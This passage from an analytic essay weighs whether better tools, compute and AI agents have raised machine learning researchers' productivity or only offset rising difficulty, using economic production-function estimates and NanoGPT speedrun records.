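These criticisms apply more to individual papers than to the long-run trend. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular vision models with little tuning of their settings and still found that efficiency had improved 44-fold. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gain of that size. Ho and colleagues describe a similar exercise by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who updated the training methods of a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and reduced its error rate by 60% without changing its size.

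Model rankings stayed stable on new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which is further evidence that researchers had not merely adapted their models to the original images. If they had, the best models should have lost their advantage on the new ones. This result covers two image benchmarks and does not show that a higher score makes a model more useful outside such tests. Epoch AI notes that companies can train language models to do well on benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to ordinary use, and expects this to inflate estimates of efficiency somewhat.

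Better tuning can also count as progress when measuring efficiency. If researchers find settings that let a model reach the same accuracy with half the training, the next user needs half the computing power, even if nobody has invented a new method. But estimates of efficiency count only the final training run. A team that uses a hundred trial runs to halve the computing power needed for the last one may have used more than it saved, unless many others reuse the result.

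Progress in language models may have come from only a few ideas. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, most of the gain from the LSTM to current transformers came from two changes: adopting the transformer and better balancing model size with training data. If so, average progress per researcher poorly describes what most researchers contributed. Many worked on methods that failed or made little difference, though some of that work may have been necessary to find those two changes.

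## Did better tools raise productivity or only offset rising difficulty?

Better tools have made machine learning researchers much faster at any given task. Whether that gain was larger or smaller than the rise in difficulty is unclear, because the two appear in the data only as a ratio:

measured progress per researcher = work that tools let a researcher do / work that each advance takes

Suppose a researcher can run 12 tests a year and needs 4 of them to find one improvement. The table compares that year with two possible versions of a later year.

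| | Tests per researcher | Tests needed per improvement | Improvements per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Later year, better tools | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Later year, same tools | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Output per researcher falls by a third in both versions. With better tools, researchers run twice as many tests but need three times as many for each improvement. With the same tools, a 1.5-fold rise in difficulty has the same effect. A reader cannot tell from the last column alone which happened. The difference matters because, without the better tools, researchers who needed 12 tests per improvement would have found only one a year instead of two.

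Separating the two requires either a direct measure of one of them or a test that holds one of them fixed.

### Computing power per researcher

Computing power is probably the most important tool in machine learning, and it is easier to measure than most. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. The number of staff at the leading laboratories recently grew two- to threefold a year, so training compute per employee grew roughly 1.4- to 2-fold a year.

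Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, offer a way to estimate how much that should matter. They use a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how two inputs combine:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

- Y is research output.
- K is the stock of computing power.
- L is the number of researchers.
- A is everything else that affects output.

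The exponent of 0.2 means that 1% more computing power raises output by 0.2%. Dividing both sides by L gives output per researcher:

Y / L = A · (K / L)^0.2

If nothing else changes, a researcher needs 32 times as much computing power to double their output. If computing power per researcher grew 1.4- to 2-fold a year, output per researcher would rise by roughly 6% to 15% a year. Software tools and the difficulty of the problems both affect A, so if A stayed constant, their effects must have roughly cancelled out.

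Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent from payroll data. In the US industry for scientific research and development services, employees' pay came to about 80% of value added in 2017, which leaves 20% for capital, compared with about 45% in the US economy as a whole. In theory, a firm that spends its money well in competitive markets pays each input a share of value added equal to its exponent. This method keeps the authors from choosing an exponent to fit the AI data. But the industry includes research in every science, and most of it uses far less computing power than AI research does.

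The formula's predictions were compared with papers, patents, chess ratings, two well-known benchmarks and a new index. The index combines 8,858 task-dataset pairs from the Papers with Code site. It rises when the best result on a task improves, and tasks with many reported results get more weight. It has no ceiling because new tasks keep being added.

The stock of computing power doubled about every two years. If output scales with computing power raised to an exponent of 0.2, that growth alone would double output every ten years. Papers and patents grew at about that rate over the long run, but the benchmark index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years.

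One likely reason is that Douglas and Verstyuk assumed AI used a constant share of all computing power. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Over the same period, the computing power used to train milestone models doubled about every six months. If all of AI's computing power grew that fast, it would double output every 2.5 years, close to the index's growth rate.

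That match would leave A roughly constant, but only if the number of researchers barely grew. Douglas and Verstyuk set L to the number of computer scientists and systems analysts employed in the United States. If L is instead the number of authors in arXiv's AI categories, which grew by about a third a year, output would double every 1.4 years under the formula. To fit the index, A would have to fall by more than a fifth every year, which would mean that difficulty rose faster than software tools improved. The result depends on two inputs that nobody has measured well, AI's computing power and the number of researchers.

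Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the exponents from AI models themselves. They used 136 results from two vision benchmarks, ImageNet and COCO, which tests whether a model can find objects in photographs. For each result, they compared the improvement over earlier models with the computing power used for training and the authors' ability. To measure ability, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict citations and journal rank from the authors' records. The network had to compress those records into a single number, which they used as the measure.

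With both benchmarks combined, the exponent was about 0.15 to 0.18 for computing power and 0.28 to 0.30 for ability, so ten times as much computing power was associated with a 40–50% larger improvement. Depending on the statistical model, the estimates imply that a laboratory should spend 29–44% of its research budget on computing power. Most fields of US science and engineering spend less than 20% on equipment.

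These results suggest that machine learning researchers depend unusually heavily on their equipment. However, the study counts only the computing power used to train the reported model, not trial runs. A larger network often scores higher even without a new idea, so part of the estimated effect comes from building a bigger product, not from having a better research tool.

### Old ideas that gain value from new chips

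More computing power can also make past discoveries more valuable, which makes recent researchers look more productive than they are. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, the older design, and extrapolated the results to larger computing budgets. A transformer needed about 77 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach the same performance at typical 2017 budgets, and over 350 times less at 2023 budgets. Training larger models was enough to increase this advantage, without any new invention.

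In one reconstruction that follows the growing training budgets of notable models, algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales.

The other changes tested helped about equally at every size, and their benefits overlapped. In small models, all the tested changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, but multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. This overlap is one way that ideas get harder to find, because each improvement researchers adopt can leave less inefficiency for the next one to remove.

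The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. In one example, a company trains ever larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. For the same number of researchers, progress per person would therefore look rapid under the first comparison and zero under the second.

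If this account is right, growth in computing power has hidden some of the rise in difficulty. But none of the models in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers compute budgets many thousands of times larger. Researchers have also spent much less time learning how to train large LSTMs than large transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

### Can computing power replace researchers?

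How much cheaper chips help each researcher depends on whether a laboratory can use computing power in place of people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which shows how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change:

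ln(K / H) = constant + σ · ln(w / r)

K is computing power for research, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so plentiful computing power can make up for a shortage of people. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff was 2.58, which means that companies use about six times as much computing power per employee when it becomes half as expensive relative to staff. Adding chips would then be a powerful way to raise output per person.

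Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The number of such experiments is the computing power for research divided by the computing power needed to train a leading model. If both grow 100-fold, the laboratory can run no more than before. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for how easily large experiments and researchers can replace each other. Negative values are impossible in Whitfill and Wu's model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that they cannot replace each other at all.

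The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about tools. If output depends on raw computing power, cheaper chips let each person do far more. But if it depends on large experiments, the growing size of those experiments is a form of rising difficulty that can offset the entire gain from cheaper chips.

The study cannot settle which version is right. It has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much as training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in their data, even if it actually changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources.

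Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson's estimate for vision research was close to 1, between the other two estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves open for future research whether experimental compute is a bottleneck.

Laboratories could avoid the bottleneck if small experiments reliably predicted what works in large models. The results for LSTMs and transformers suggest that such predictions have limits, because the most valuable changes showed only a small part of their benefit at small scale. Researchers who tested only small models might have discarded those changes.

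### Larger teams and longer reference lists

Papers may offer more direct evidence that problems have become harder. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, people have to learn more before they can add to it, so they specialize and work in larger teams. According to *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026), researchers have often attributed the growth of teams to this "burden of knowledge". AI papers fit the pattern, since both their teams and their reference lists have grown.

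Changes in customs and search tools could explain both trends. Reviewers may expect more citations, search tools make relevant papers easier to find, and laboratories may list people as authors whom they once only thanked. Teams also grew much less in mathematics, although a new mathematician usually has to learn far more old work than a new machine learning researcher. If the burden of knowledge were the main cause, we would expect teams to have grown at least as fast in mathematics.

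People also keep moving into machine learning from other fields, which would be surprising if everyone needed years of preparation. But many of them join large teams, so their coauthors may supply the specialist knowledge.

Tools can also reduce how much researchers need to know, because pretrained models and assistants supply some skills that once required a coauthor. Team size may therefore understate how much knowledge a project now requires. It would be better to check whether AI researchers publish their first papers later in life or change subfields less often than they used to.

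### Tests with a fixed goal

Keeping the goal the same removes some of the ambiguity, because researchers can't respond to better tools by choosing a more ambitious problem. The three tests below hold different things fixed.

| Test | Held fixed | Free to change | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing GPT-2 | The target performance | Chips, data, software and known methods | How much cheaper an old result has become |
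| NanoGPT speedrun records | The target performance, chips and data | Methods, research tools and the supply of unused ideas | Whether tools kept up with difficulty |
| AI agents starting from one record | The target performance, chips, data and starting code | The agent | How much better the agents became |

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips, which took 168 hours and cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy trained a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on the same 22 tests, according to his account quoted in Willison (2026). Training took about three hours on eight newer chips and cost $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years.

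Gundlach breaks down the savings in an earlier reproduction by Karpathy, which cost $672 in 2024. Chips had become about 10 times cheaper per operation, and better data and training practices had cut the number of operations about threefold. Software that used the chips more fully may account for the remaining factor of a little over two. These figures are rough, so software's true contribution could be negligible or considerably larger.

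The improvement in tools for reaching an old goal is therefore very large. But these figures cover only machine costs and running times, and nobody recorded how many hours people worked in 2019 or 2026. Karpathy also knew that the goal was reachable and which methods worked, so the comparison doesn't measure how hard it is to find the next improvement.

The NanoGPT speedrun is more informative about new improvements. In this public contest, people train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using a fixed collection of web text and eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes without faster chips.

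At first, contributors mostly caught up with existing research. By METR's classification, imported ideas produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas a 3.0-fold speedup, and ideas invented for the contest a 1.6-fold speedup. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. One early contributor got a 30% speedup largely by switching to FlexAttention, then a new PyTorch feature. Progress per hour of work looks high in such cases because the people who built the feature did most of the work outside the contest.

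In a separate study, METR (2026) estimated the effort behind each record. Early in the contest, a 1% improvement took about $200 worth of work, or a little over an hour at the study's assumed wage. Since January 2025, it has taken about 16 hours. The effort required rose sharply as ready-made ideas became scarcer, but then stayed roughly level while contributors cut the training time by another half.

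Two leading contributors told METR that they had not become faster at finding improvements with experience. Their software and intuition had improved, but the remaining ideas had become harder to find. This is the most direct evidence available that better tools and rising difficulty offset each other.

The evidence is still thin. Contributors recalled their hours for only six records, and METR used a language model to estimate the effort for the rest from the code and discussions. The two methods agreed poorly. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work, while the model estimated about 7. METR also had no data on people who tried and never found an improvement.

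Much of the effort behind a late record can go into failed experiments. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students went through dozens of them before finding a change that cut the record by 0.6 seconds, or less than 1%, to 81.2 seconds.

Faster training is also a research tool, because contributors can do twice as many runs on the same chips when each takes half as long. If testing speed had been their main limit, constant hours per improvement would mean that difficulty had roughly doubled since early 2025. But one contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If so, faster runs saved little time, and difficulty may have risen much less.

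The dates of the records alone would be a misleading measure of how hard it was to find improvements. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months. A change in the number of people working on the problem could produce this pattern, and ideas probably did not become scarce in the spring and plentiful again by summer.

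AI agents allow a cleaner test because many agents can start from the same code. METR started six models from record 78 and gave each up to $10,000 for model fees and computing power. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved training speed by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. The problem was equally hard for all the models, so rising difficulty cannot explain the difference.

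These gains are about as large as those from one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50–60% of the speedup came from changes worth accepting, and described the agents' work as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

But the agents have improved quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that agents struggled even to reproduce a known record when they started from the one before it. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 newer models in a related contest about optimizers, the part of the training code that adjusts the parameters. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record in nearly nine days. Its published 24-hour score implies that it had closed about 41% by then, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5.

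Some of that progress could have come from memory. When METR started agents from a much older record, the agents named and applied later improvements they had seen in training. Both sets of runs also tested agents working alone. A researcher who directs an agent may gain more than these results suggest, or may lose some of the gain by checking its work.

### The case for each answer

There is a convincing case that researchers achieve more with today's tools than they would without them. Newer agents found improvements that older ones missed in the same code, and GPT-2 now costs a six-hundredth as much to train. A researcher who had to derive every gradient by hand and use chips from 2012 could contribute little to today's language models. But these comparisons are between researchers with and without tools at the same moment, so we cannot conclude from them that researchers now achieve more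 than their predecessors did on easier problems.

The best evidence that tools only kept pace with rising difficulty is that each 1% improvement in the speedrun has steadily taken 16 hours of work. If the returns to research are about 1, each researcher's absolute contribution to algorithmic efficiency has also stayed roughly constant. Difficulty may have risen partly because tools improved, which would explain why the two grew at the same rate better than coincidence does. Researchers choose problems that are just within reach, so a laboratory with ten times as much computing power trains larger models. Reviewers also ask for more experiments when they know experiments are easy to run.

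That explanation applies less well to the speedrun, where the goal and the chips are fixed. The balance there may simply reflect a short period and rough estimates of effort. METR doubts that the effort needed for a 1% improvement would stay constant over a wider range.

One can argue for leaving the question open because reasonable choices of method reverse the answer. Under different methods, the same 27 observations imply that computing power can easily replace researchers or cannot replace them at all. Estimates of the returns to research range from well below 1 to above 3, depending on how one measures efficiency and who counts as a researcher. More benchmark scores and author counts would not help much, because both reflect only how much tools improved relative to difficulty.

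Companies could publish some of the missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Figures for spending on experiments would be especially useful, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume them.

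An experiment could separate the effect of better tools from that of rising difficulty more directly. The speedrun's old code is still available, so researchers of similar skill could start from either an early record or a late one, using either 2024 tools or current ones. Comparing the two sets of tools on the same code would measure the gain from tools, and comparing the two records with the same tools would measure the rise in difficulty. The participants would have to be unfamiliar with the later records, and any AI models they used could not have been trained on them.
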